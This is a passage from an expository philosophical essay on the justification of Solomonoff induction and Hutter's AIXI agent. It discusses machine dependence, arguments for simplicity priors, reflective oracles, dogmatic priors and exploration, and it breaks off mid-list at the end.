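The convergence reply has a further weakness when people combine it with the usual answer to a separate objection, that no program can compute M. The usual answer is that people can use approximations. Neth argues that the two replies conflict. His paper, which appeared in *Philosophy of Science* in 2023, reasons roughly as follows:

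1. Universal machines disagree about finite data, and nobody has a principled reason to prefer one.
2. To answer this objection, defenders rely on the convergence of universal priors.
3. No program can compute these priors, so defenders rely on computable approximations for actual predictions.
4. A usable approximation must itself be a computable probability measure.
5. Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
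6. Two approximations may therefore differ about which sequences have probability zero, and then nothing guarantees that they converge.

Neth supports the fourth premise by arguing that people need their predictions after a finite time, and that probabilities that break the usual axioms can lead someone to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The fifth premise follows from Putnam's procedure, because a predictor that never gives the correct symbol more than an even chance assigns the whole sequence probability zero.

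An example close to one of Neth's illustrates the sixth premise. Let one measure be the fair coin, and let another put half its weight on the fair coin and half on "ones for ever". After ten ones, the mixed measure gives another 1 a probability above 99.9%, but the fair coin still gives it 1/2 and always will. Sterkenburg's point that any computable method approximates some universal prior also applies to the fair coin. The fair coin may look like a poor approximation to M, but ruling it out would require a standard that the theory doesn't supply.

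The disagreement can also grow. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one person's prior gives some event a positive probability and another's gives it zero, the first person must assign a positive probability to the two of them moving toward maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence. In the example, the mixed measure becomes nearly certain that the ones will never stop, while the fair-coin measure always gives this a probability of zero.

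A defender could deny the fourth premise. An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that an agent's probabilities are those of M itself and the approximations are only tools for reporting them, just as someone whose calculator rounds π can still mean π. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that no program can compute. The comparison with π also fails, because people can calculate π to a known precision, but nobody can tell how close an approximation is to M. Given enough computing time, two approximations to the same M converge on any fixed record. But the record keeps growing, and Putnam's procedure still works against any computable rule for adding time as it grows.

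One could also reject the sixth premise by accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all have to exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance. Neth objects that this adds the kind of assumption beyond computability that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. In practice the assumption could be mild, since the approximations could share a very long list of hypotheses, but they would still be ordinary Bayesian methods with a limited list. Denying the first premise would require a natural machine, which nobody has found, and even then people would have to choose among ways of approximating its prior.

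The easiest response is to deny that machine dependence needs an answer. Neth says that his argument creates no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who don't expect all honest people to agree on a prior. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* likewise allows that the machine may encode what the observer already knows. But a defender who gives this response can no longer say that Solomonoff induction shows why we should expect green emeralds, because someone who uses V and expects blue ones has followed the method just as faithfully.

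## Arguments that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief

Agreeing on a universal machine would give every hypothesis a definite program length, but it would not explain why shorter programs deserve more weight. One way to explain this is to start with no preference and show that a preference for simplicity follows.

### Indifference over programs

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that if several theories fit the observations, we should keep them all. One of his followers gave the example of a dead body seen from far away. Poison, disease or an attack could have killed the person, and an observer who can't get closer has to consider every possible cause. Statisticians use similar reasoning when they apply the *principle of indifference*, which gives hypotheses equal probability when there is no reason to prefer any of them.

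Rathmanner and Hutter think this principle goes wrong if people apply it directly to explanations. If a watch shows one o'clock, the watch may be right. But it could also be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow, or ten o'clock and a friend set the watch forward three hours as a joke. If all these explanations were equally probable, the watch would be useless.

Rathmanner and Hutter get a better result by applying indifference to the input of a universal machine. If all input strings of a given length are equally probable, the padding argument gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), so shorter programs get more weight without an explicit preference for them. They say this can be seen as "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

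Indifference gives different probabilities depending on which possibilities are treated as equally probable. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves describe this problem for draws from an urn of black and white balls. In a small version with ten draws, two people both claim to know nothing about the urn. One treats all eleven possible numbers of black balls as equally probable, so ten black balls and five black balls each have a probability of about 9%. The other treats all 1,024 possible sequences of draws as equally probable. Five black balls then have a probability of about 25%, because 252 sequences contain exactly five, and ten black balls have a probability of only 0.1%.

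The same choice comes up with programs. In the padding argument, two input strings count as separate cases even if they differ only in bits that the machine never reads. Counting output strings instead would be just as impartial, and it leads back to the fair-coin prior.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the universal prior, unlike a uniform one, hardly changes when people redescribe the hypotheses. Suppose f is a rule for translating one description into another, such as replacing the proportion of black balls with its square root. Then

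K(f(ν)) ≤ K(ν) + K(f) + a constant

so a simple translation can lower a hypothesis's weight only by a limited factor. This is a real advantage over the uniform prior. But it only shows that the weights are stable for someone who has already adopted them. The limited factor is also the same kind of constant that separates two universal machines, and such constants can be large enough to reverse a prediction.

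Sterkenburg points out that the input bits in this construction can come from any computable measure that gives each single infinite sequence probability zero, not just from a fair coin. If a coin lands on 1 with probability 0.9, a program of twenty 1s has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, while a program of two 0s has a probability of 1%. The longer program gets about twelve times the weight of the shorter one. Yet every prior that a universal machine produces from this coin is also the prior of some universal machine fed with fair tosses. The family of universal priors therefore doesn't depend on treating inputs of equal length as equally probable, and ignorance doesn't require anyone to choose the fair coin.

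### Why the weights must fall

Anyone who keeps all the hypotheses, as Epicurus advised, also has to favour short programs over extremely long ones, for a purely arithmetical reason. The weights of infinitely many programs must have a finite total, so only finitely many programs can have a weight above any given threshold. For any program with a positive weight, there is therefore a length beyond which every program weighs less.

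This is true, but it has little to do with length. The weights have to fall along a list of the hypotheses in any order. Suppose we list all programs from shortest to longest, reverse the order of the first million, and give the program in position n of the new list a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The program that was originally in position one million now has half of the total weight, and the shortest program has about one trillionth. The weights still fall along the new list, but among the first million programs they favour the longer ones.

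Counting gives a minimum rate at which the average weight of hypotheses must fall as they get longer. If a language has 2^ℓ hypotheses of ℓ bits, their average weight is at most 2^(−ℓ). This limits only the average, so one long hypothesis can still have a large weight. The weights can also fall much faster than this.

Rathmanner and Hutter have a stronger reply, which is that any other reasonable prior gives about the same error bounds as the universal prior, or worse ones. The reason is an inequality. Let w be any set of weights that a program can approximate from below. Then there is a constant C such that

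w(ν) ≤ C · 2^(−K(ν)) for every hypothesis ν

because w can serve as the basis of a code in which hypotheses with more weight have shorter codewords. Weights of 2^(−K(ν)) therefore fall about as slowly as such weights can. A person who uses them loses at most a fixed number of bits more than a person who uses w, on any data. This gives even someone who doesn't believe that the world is simple a reason to use them.

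However, the constant C can be as large as the disagreement that the inequality was supposed to settle. Suppose w puts 90% of its weight on "ones until T, then zeros", where T is a typical number near a billion. Specifying T takes about 30 bits, so a program for w needs at least about 30 bits, and C can be a billion or more. The inequality holds, but a person who uses w still expects a switch at T.

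### Flexible theories

Some Bayesians have tried to derive the preference for simplicity from Bayes' rule itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes their argument that a flexible theory fits many possible observations and so gives each one a low probability.

Suppose a rigid theory predicts exactly what we observed, while a flexible theory has a parameter with 100 possible settings, only one of which makes the same prediction. If all the settings are equally probable, our observations have a probability of 1/100 under the flexible theory, compared with 1 under the rigid theory. If both theories started with a probability of 1/2, the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of the rigid one.

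The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that this argument is circular. If the two theories each start with a probability of 1/2, each of the flexible theory's 100 settings gets only 1/200. If the rigid theory and each setting instead start with a probability of 1/101, the rigid theory and the one setting that fits the observations end up equally probable. Bayes' rule allows either starting point. Solomonoff induction comes out near the first, because picking out one of 100 settings takes about 6.6 bits, which lowers a setting's weight by a factor of about 2^6.6, or 100. But this result depends on Solomonoff induction's weights, which themselves need to be justified.

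The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys simply postulated that simpler laws have higher prior probabilities, and he measured simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters. Karl Popper pointed out that this can break the rules of probability. A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so "the planets move in circles" can't be more probable than "the planets move in ellipses", even though a circle has fewer parameters. Jeffreys's defenders answer that the comparison should be between circles and ellipses that aren't circles. Solomonoff induction mostly avoids this problem because it compares individual laws, such as one particular circle and one particular elongated ellipse, neither of which implies the other. But the postulate itself still has no support. The philosopher Richard Swinburne accepts this and holds that the link between simplicity and truth is a basic principle that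 nothing more fundamental can justify. His view won't persuade anyone who doesn't already find the principle obvious.

### The argument from reliability

The convergence theorem might seem to offer the missing support. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, the authors of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, write that people widely believe in a link between compressing data and predicting well but that apparently nobody had rigorously proved it before. They offer a proof that compression "is almost always the best strategy" for predictors like Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sets out the argument that he finds in this and similar passages:

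1. Predictors based on universal priors prefer simple continuations of the data, in the sense of continuations that make the whole sequence more compressible.
2. These predictors converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that prefer simplicity converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case.

If the argument worked, it would turn a preference that looks like a matter of taste into a guarantee of finding the truth. To refute it, Sterkenburg asks which property of the predictors makes them converge, without disputing the convergence theorem itself. His answer uses a result that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013.

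Their result, which Sterkenburg calls a *representation theorem*, is that two ways of building a predictor yield exactly the same set of predictors. One way is to feed fair coin tosses to a universal machine. The other is to average over all semi-computable semi-measures, using any positive weights that a program can approximate from below.

The rough reason is that a universal machine needs a compiler for each hypothesis, and the probability of producing that compiler by coin tosses acts as the hypothesis's weight. Conversely, one can build a machine to match any chosen weights. A hypothesis with a weight of 1/4 gets a two-bit compiler, and one with a weight of 3/8 gets both a two-bit and a three-bit compiler. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter regarded the theorem as a small improvement on the known fact that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg thinks its philosophical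 importance is much greater.

To explain how he reads it, he compares it with a theorem that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Some predictors use only the number of ones and zeros observed so far, ignoring their order. De Finetti proved that these are exactly the predictors one gets by averaging over bent coins. So people who ignore the order are in effect assuming that the data come from a bent coin. In the same way, people who use a universal prior are in effect assuming that the data come from a semi-computable source.

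A more general fact about Bayesian prediction completes the refutation. If one hypothesis in a list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on is the true source, the predictions converge to the true probabilities whatever weights the hypotheses are given, as long as each weight is above zero. The total expected error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ of the true hypothesis's weight. The proof is the same as Solomonoff's.

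For example, a statistician might consider only coins whose chance of landing heads is a whole percentage, from 0% to 100%, and give all 101 possibilities equal weight. If the true chance is a whole percentage, her predictions will converge to it, with a total expected error of at most 6.7 bits. This guarantee doesn't show that nature prefers whole percentages, or that preferring them leads to the truth, because it applies only if her assumption is correct.

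With these two results, the argument for simplicity turns into something much weaker:

1. Predictors based on universal priors assume a semi-computable source.
2. Predictors that assume a semi-computable source converge if the source is semi-computable.

As Sterkenburg puts it, "We got out what we put in, after all."

If the first million programs in the list are reversed, half of the weight goes to the millionth program and almost none to the shortest. By the representation theorem, these weights also belong to the universal prior of some machine. Its predictions converge for every computable source, as they do on an ordinary machine, because dominance is enough for convergence and both sets of weights have it. So convergence can't be a reason to favour short programs over long ones.

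The bound on M's total error is proportional to K(μ), so M learns simple laws quickly. This speed is a reason to prefer the usual weights only if the actual laws are simple on the usual machine, because the reversed weights, like any other prior, give better bounds for the laws they weight more heavily. A defender who appeals to speed therefore has to assume that the actual laws are simple, but the aim was to show that simplicity leads to the truth without assuming this.

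Sterkenburg leaves open one defence, that someone might show that computability itself gives "simple" a privileged meaning. Even then, he adds, simplicity wouldn't produce the convergence, since Bayesian predictors converge under any such assumption.

### Preferring simple theories without believing them more

Some philosophers defend simplicity as a policy without claiming that simple theories are more probable. Popper, for instance, wanted scientists to try simple theories first because they rule out more and are easier to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample based on Goodman's grue. "All emeralds are green until 11 pm today, when they will turn blue" is easier to refute than "all emeralds are green", but testing it first would be absurd.

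A more practical argument comes from fitting curves to noisy measurements. A flexible curve can bend to follow the noise, which makes it fit the old data better and predict new data worse. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober base a defence of simplicity on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict:

estimated accuracy = (log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k) / N

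Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, N is the number of data points, and the log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the data. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises this logarithm by more than 1, which makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Solomonoff induction applies a similar penalty, since an extra bit of program length has to double the probability of the data to be worth adding.

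Forster and Sober don't claim that simple theories are more likely to be true. They accept that a false but simple model can predict better than a realistic one. The theorem also assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old data, so it can't help with Hume's question.

Oliver Schulte and Kevin Kelly have a different argument, which uses no probabilities. They compare policies by how many times people who follow them might have to change their minds before reaching the truth. In Schulte's example, physicists are looking for a particle that their instruments will eventually detect if it exists. One policy is to deny that the particle exists until someone detects it, which requires at most one change of mind. Another is to believe in the particle at first and give up after 10,000 failed attempts, which may require two, because the particle could turn up on attempt 10,001.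 Both policies eventually lead to the truth, but the first, which follows Ockham's razor, requires fewer changes of mind in the worst case. Kelly argues that refined versions of this argument cover a wide range of scientific problems.

The argument depends on detections being conclusive, unlike failures to detect, but in practice instruments give false alarms. Kelly has yet to extend the argument to statistical hypotheses, though he is optimistic about doing so.

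The argument from counting changes of mind also depends on which hypotheses are considered. If emeralds might turn blue at any time, someone who expects green until a blue one appears will change her mind at most once, while someone who starts by expecting a change at a particular date may have to change hers twice. But if the only alternative to "always green" is a change at one known date T, someone who starts with either hypothesis will change her mind at most once, at T, so counting changes of mind gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

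Even where the argument works, it justifies a policy but doesn't establish any probabilities. A physicist could deny that the particle exists, to avoid having to change her mind later, while thinking it is as likely to exist as not. Solomonoff induction needs more than a policy because it has to assign a probability to each prediction.

### Norton's view that facts do the work

John Norton thinks that the search for a general justification is a mistake. He holds that there are no universal rules of inductive inference (*Simplicity as a Surrogate*, 2012). In his view, which came up in the debate over meta-induction, facts about a subject make an induction good or bad. His book *The Material Theory of Induction* therefore treats good appeals to simplicity as "veiled references to background facts or assumptions".

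Tides are one of his examples. People predict them by adding up waves whose periods match the motions of the moon and the sun. Another family of curves could fit the same records, perhaps with fewer parameters, but the waves are a good choice because people know that the moon and the sun cause the tides. Sober makes a similar point about biology. Biologists often say that explanations by group selection, in which traits spread because they benefit whole groups, are less parsimonious than explanations by individual selection. He argues that this judgment really rests on the belief that the conditions for group selection are rare.

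Norton also rejects Thomas Kuhn's description of simplicity as a value that scientists hold. A community can choose its values, but whether preferring simple theories leads to true ones depends on the world.

The material theory conflicts most clearly with Solomonoff induction over how to extend the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Solomonoff induction is supposed to give an answer without background facts, but *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a chapter on the material theory, calls the problem insoluble without them. If the numbers are the distances that a falling stone covers in successive seconds, in suitable units, the next one is 9, because the stone accelerates at a constant rate. If they are the first four numbers drawn in a lottery, they don't support any particular continuation.

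Kevin Kelly replies that scientists typically turn to simplicity when their background knowledge doesn't settle which theory to choose, so this knowledge can't be what guides them. A different philosopher, Thomas Kelly, also thinks that the natural place to challenge Norton is an induction that seems rational even though nobody knows any relevant local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton against a detailed criticism of this kind by Richard Dawid. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes about induction concern its standards and aims, and that facts about particular cases can't settle those disputes. In the argument about changes of mind, for example, two people could agree on every fact about the particle and still disagree about whether changing one's mind is something to avoid.

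Norton's account fits well with the view that a reasoner's universal machine encodes what the reasoner already knows. But it has trouble explaining how inquiry began. People learned about gravity and the moon by induction, which on his view required earlier facts, and learning those required still earlier ones. Bayesians face the same regress when they ask where the first prior came from, though Solomonoff at least proposed a place for it to stop.

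### No-free-lunch theorems and neural networks

The *no-free-lunch theorems* in machine learning seem to show that no preference can help, because all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible data sets. For example, among the eight sequences of three bits, each opening pair is followed once by 0 and once by 1. A method that extends patterns and a method that expects every pattern to break are therefore each right half of the time.

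Averaging in this way amounts to assuming that a fair coin produces the data, an assumption Rathmanner and Hutter call misguided. Real data look very different from coin tosses. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, but ordinary compression software can often shrink a long English text to less than half its size.

The reply is a good objection to the uniform average, but it relies on data that people have already seen, and extending it to future data is itself an induction. It also doesn't show which kind of simplicity real data have. Sterkenburg draws a more modest conclusion from the theorems, that every usable method needs restrictive assumptions, and this doesn't depend on the uniform average.

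He applies this to an experiment that Chris Mingard and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They wanted to know why neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers, do so well on data they haven't seen before. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which are rules that give a yes or no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, there are 128 combinations and 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38.

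Mingard and colleagues set a network's adjustable numbers at random and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is its complexity as estimated by Lempel-Ziv compression. At that rate, a function whose estimated complexity is ten bits higher comes up about 1,000 times less often. The pattern hardly depended on how they chose the random numbers. They suggest that networks may generalise well because this bias matches the structure of real data, and they note a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction.

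Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but he doesn't think it supports Solomonoff's prior. Every predictor favours short descriptions in some code, so a match with one popular compression method doesn't reveal a universal kind of simplicity. He would rather ask which data suit this bias and which don't. Lempel-Ziv compression works by finding repeated passages, and it can barely compress the binary digits of π. A large enough table of function outputs that followed those digits would look about as complex as coin tosses by this measure, although a short program can print the whole table.

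## What AIXI must assume in addition

Solomonoff induction only predicts, so its mistakes don't affect the data it receives next. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, also chooses actions, which affect what it observes later. It therefore needs stronger versions of the assumptions about computable laws, lasting regularities and simplicity.

### AIXI's formula

AIXI interacts with an environment in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to a final step m. At each step it picks the action aₜ that maximises

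Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_p 2^(−length(p))

where the last sum covers every program p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program p is a hypothesis about the environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and it must print each percept before reading any later action. Its weight halves with each extra bit of length, as in the universal prior M. The sum excludes programs that would have printed different percepts in the past. The bracket contains the total reward from now until step m.

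The alternating symbols on the left represent turns. On the environment's turn, the formula sums over every possible percept, and on the agent's turn, the agent chooses the best action. AIXI can therefore plan different actions for different observations.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture of environments. This mixture has the same form as the Bayesian mixtures used for prediction. The paper also proposes an alternative, AIQI, which predicts future rewards without modelling the environment. But AIQI still needs a class of predictors and a prior over them.

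*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists AIXI's core assumptions as a computable environment, the universal prior, and a time horizon or a scheme for discounting later rewards. Solomonoff induction doesn't need the third assumption because it involves no choice about how much the distant future matters.

The probability lost to programs that stop printing matters little for prediction, but an agent has to assign a value to it. AIXI's standard definition with discounting counts zero reward after a program stops. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what comes next. They recover the standard values as a special case of a method for calculating expectations under such ignorance.

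### Worlds that contain AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses describe an environment that is separate from the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI could learn that a falling rock would end its rewards, but it has no hypothesis in which the rock changes how AIXI chooses actions.

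No program can compute AIXI's actions, but AIXI's hypotheses don't have to predict them because they take them as inputs. If the environment contains a second AIXI, however, the first one's percepts depend on the second one's actions, which no program can compute, so the true environment isn't among the first one's hypotheses.

AIXI can't exist in a computable world, so no agent there will ever meet one, but agents that could exist have a similar problem. A Bayesian agent that averages over a class of environments usually needs more computing power than any environment in the class, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Two such agents of equal power therefore can't normally include each other among their hypotheses.

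In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied people who play the same game repeatedly, each choosing the best response to their own beliefs. They showed that if each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by switching strategy alone. Such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

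Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. One such class contains, for each t, the strategy "cooperate until step t, or until the other player defects, then defect forever", plus a version that never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

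### Reflective oracles

If two players try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, without end. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a way to avoid this regress in 2015, an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. It answers questions of the form "does machine T, given input x, print 1 with probability greater than p?" The machines use random bits and may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, and it also has some freedom in how it answers when T might never print anything.

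The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine prints each symbol half the time, and the oracle's answers are consistent.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose actions. Suppose action A has an expected reward of 0.7 and action B has 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 does so with probability above 1/2. The oracle answers yes, and the agent takes A. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random.

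Leike and colleagues prove that the class of environments computable with a reflective oracle includes both the Bayesian mixture over the class and environments that contain other agents of the same type. They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, as M's predictions are. The oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers remove the necessary information.

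*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to games with any finite number of actions. Leike and Taylor, who co-wrote it, acknowledge there that their earlier paper had not correctly stated or proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The new proof shows that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing sides nearly at random, although Bayesian decision theory does not require them to randomise.

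John Nachbar's earlier impossibility results, which had suggested that there was no such solution, don't apply to the reflective class. They assume a class in which every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart, which always takes an action that the randomising one takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class contains strategies without such a counterpart.

The solution assumes that the environment is computable given a particular oracle, rather than simply computable, and all the players must share that oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption is less strange for an agent predicting itself, since the agent can use one oracle for both itself and its environment.

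A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and predict both with a universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even if the environment just returns the last action as the reward. Each action in the sequence is then followed by a copy of itself, and M can fail to predict such sequences if an adversary chooses the actions. Nobody knows whether the agent would choose such actions itself. Rescaling M into a proper measure makes its predictions converge in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions.

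*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each hypothesis its agents consider describes a whole universe that includes the agent. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that prefers short programs treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do. Such an agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

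### Traps and untried actions

A predictor can recover when a regularity breaks, but for an agent, one mistake can be permanent.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. Both worlds have short programs, and nothing the agent sees beforehand distinguishes them. If it always picks the same door, it gets nothing in one of the worlds. If it picks at random, its expected reward in at least one of them is no more than half of what is available. So no agent can be sure of eventually doing as well in every computable environment as someone who knew the environment from the start.

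Researchers can respond by considering only environments that allow recovery. One example is the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally in this class if it looks further and further ahead over time. But ergodicity is a much stronger assumption than computability, and it excludes environments where the agent can die.

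Another response is to weaken the guarantee. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable. An agent that has walked through the wrong door meets this standard, because the best it can still achieve is zero.

AIXI's estimate of the reward it will get by following its own policy converges to the true value, but this guarantee doesn't cover actions it doesn't take. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't have this gap, because a passive predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent that never opens a particular door has no record of what happens behind it, so there is no past regularity there to continue. Its expectations about that door come from its prior and from what the results of its other actions imply under its hypotheses.

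### A prior that AIXI never tests

Leike and Hutter use this gap to show how much AIXI depends on the universal machine. They start with any computable policy, such as "always press button A", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. The new mixture is

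ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is as universal as the original. They call the corresponding prior *dogmatic*.

Let ε be 0.1, so that ν has ten times the weight of ξ. Suppose that in reality button A always pays 0.3 and button B always pays 1. To be generous to B, assume that the whole weight of ξ is on the truth. The expected average rewards are then as follows:

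| Hypothesis | Weight | Keep pressing A | Press B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always pays 1 | 1/11 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B leads to zero reward forever | 10/11 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The agent presses A. Both hypotheses predicted a reward of 0.3, so the odds stay at ten to one and the agent presses A again. After a million presses the odds are still ten to one. The agent has predicted all its rewards correctly, yet it has received less than a third of what it could have had. It would press B only if the reward for A were less than about 0.09.

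In general, if the agent has followed the policy so far and ξ gives an expected reward above ε for continuing, then continuing is the only optimal action. Any other action has an expected reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

A passive predictor can't get stuck in this way. Even a predictor that uses the machine built to favour a switch at T drops its false belief once the data contradict it, whereas the dogmatic agent never collects the data that would contradict its belief.

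The invariance theorem doesn't help, even though the translators are short. When ε is 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. Those four bits are enough to control the agent's behaviour forever, so Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

The same construction works for other tasks. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. The choice of horizon can matter as much as the choice of machine, because this doesn't happen to an agent that maximizes only its next reward and so ignores the threat of later punishment.

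A grain of truth doesn't prevent the problem either. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective agents playing matching pennies without knowing the game. Dogmatic priors make one agent repeat heads, heads, tails forever and the other always play heads. The first agent wins two thirds of the rounds. The second never tries tails, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern.

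Two further priors cause different failures. An *indifference prior* makes all policies equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine that defines this prior reads one random bit at each step and, depending on the bit, may swap the agent's two actions, so the actions don't affect the expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a *Gödel prior*, which stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

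### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. *From AGI to ASI* calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and adds that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. The agent that presses A forever is optimal in the same sense, since pressing A is the best choice under the dogmatic prior.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure, but its score can be close to the minimum if the machines differ. To show this, Leike and Hutter put 99% of the measure's weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then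 scores at most 0.01, while agents that start differently score at least 0.99. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This doesn't depend on the machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose a rival policy does better than yours in some environment. The two must choose differently after some history. A short program can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever for your policy's choice and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in this second environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as your policy in every environment.

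"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, meaning that someone must choose a universal Turing machine before using AIXI as a standard. The paper allows that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

### Exploration and better machines

One way to avoid untested beliefs is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes acts to gain information, and its average performance approaches the best still achievable in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. Leike and Hutter doubt that anyone should want this guarantee. BayesExp has to try actions even when it believes they are probably disastrous, and an agent stuck in a trap can still satisfy the guarantee.

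*Thompson sampling* explores less directly. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. In the example with two buttons, each draw has a 1/11 chance of selecting the hypothesis that B gives a reward of 1, so the agent has a more than 99% chance of pressing B within 50 draws. If the hypothesis is true, the agent discovers this and keeps pressing B. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling with a shared reflective oracle approach a Nash equilibrium even when they don't know the game.

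But if B really is a trap, the exploring agent is just as likely to press it, and the dogmatic agent would have been right to stay away. Exploration lets the agent overcome its prior, but it is a good policy only if most mistakes are survivable. That is an additional assumption about the world, and an agent can't safely test it.

The remaining option is to exclude machines with dogmatic priors as unnatural. Leike and Hutter hope their examples will guide the search for a natural machine. Requiring short translators is too weak even for prediction, and it could also admit the dogmatic machine in the example. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and agreeing on a machine wouldn't change that.

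## In what sense the premises are held on faith

Nobody has proved that the world follows computable laws, that regularities last or that simpler hypotheses are more probable without assuming something similar at the start. Some people conclude that Solomonoff induction, or science in general, depends on faith just as religion does. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "faith", which can refer to

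- a premise that nobody can prove,
- a premise that someone holds against the evidence,
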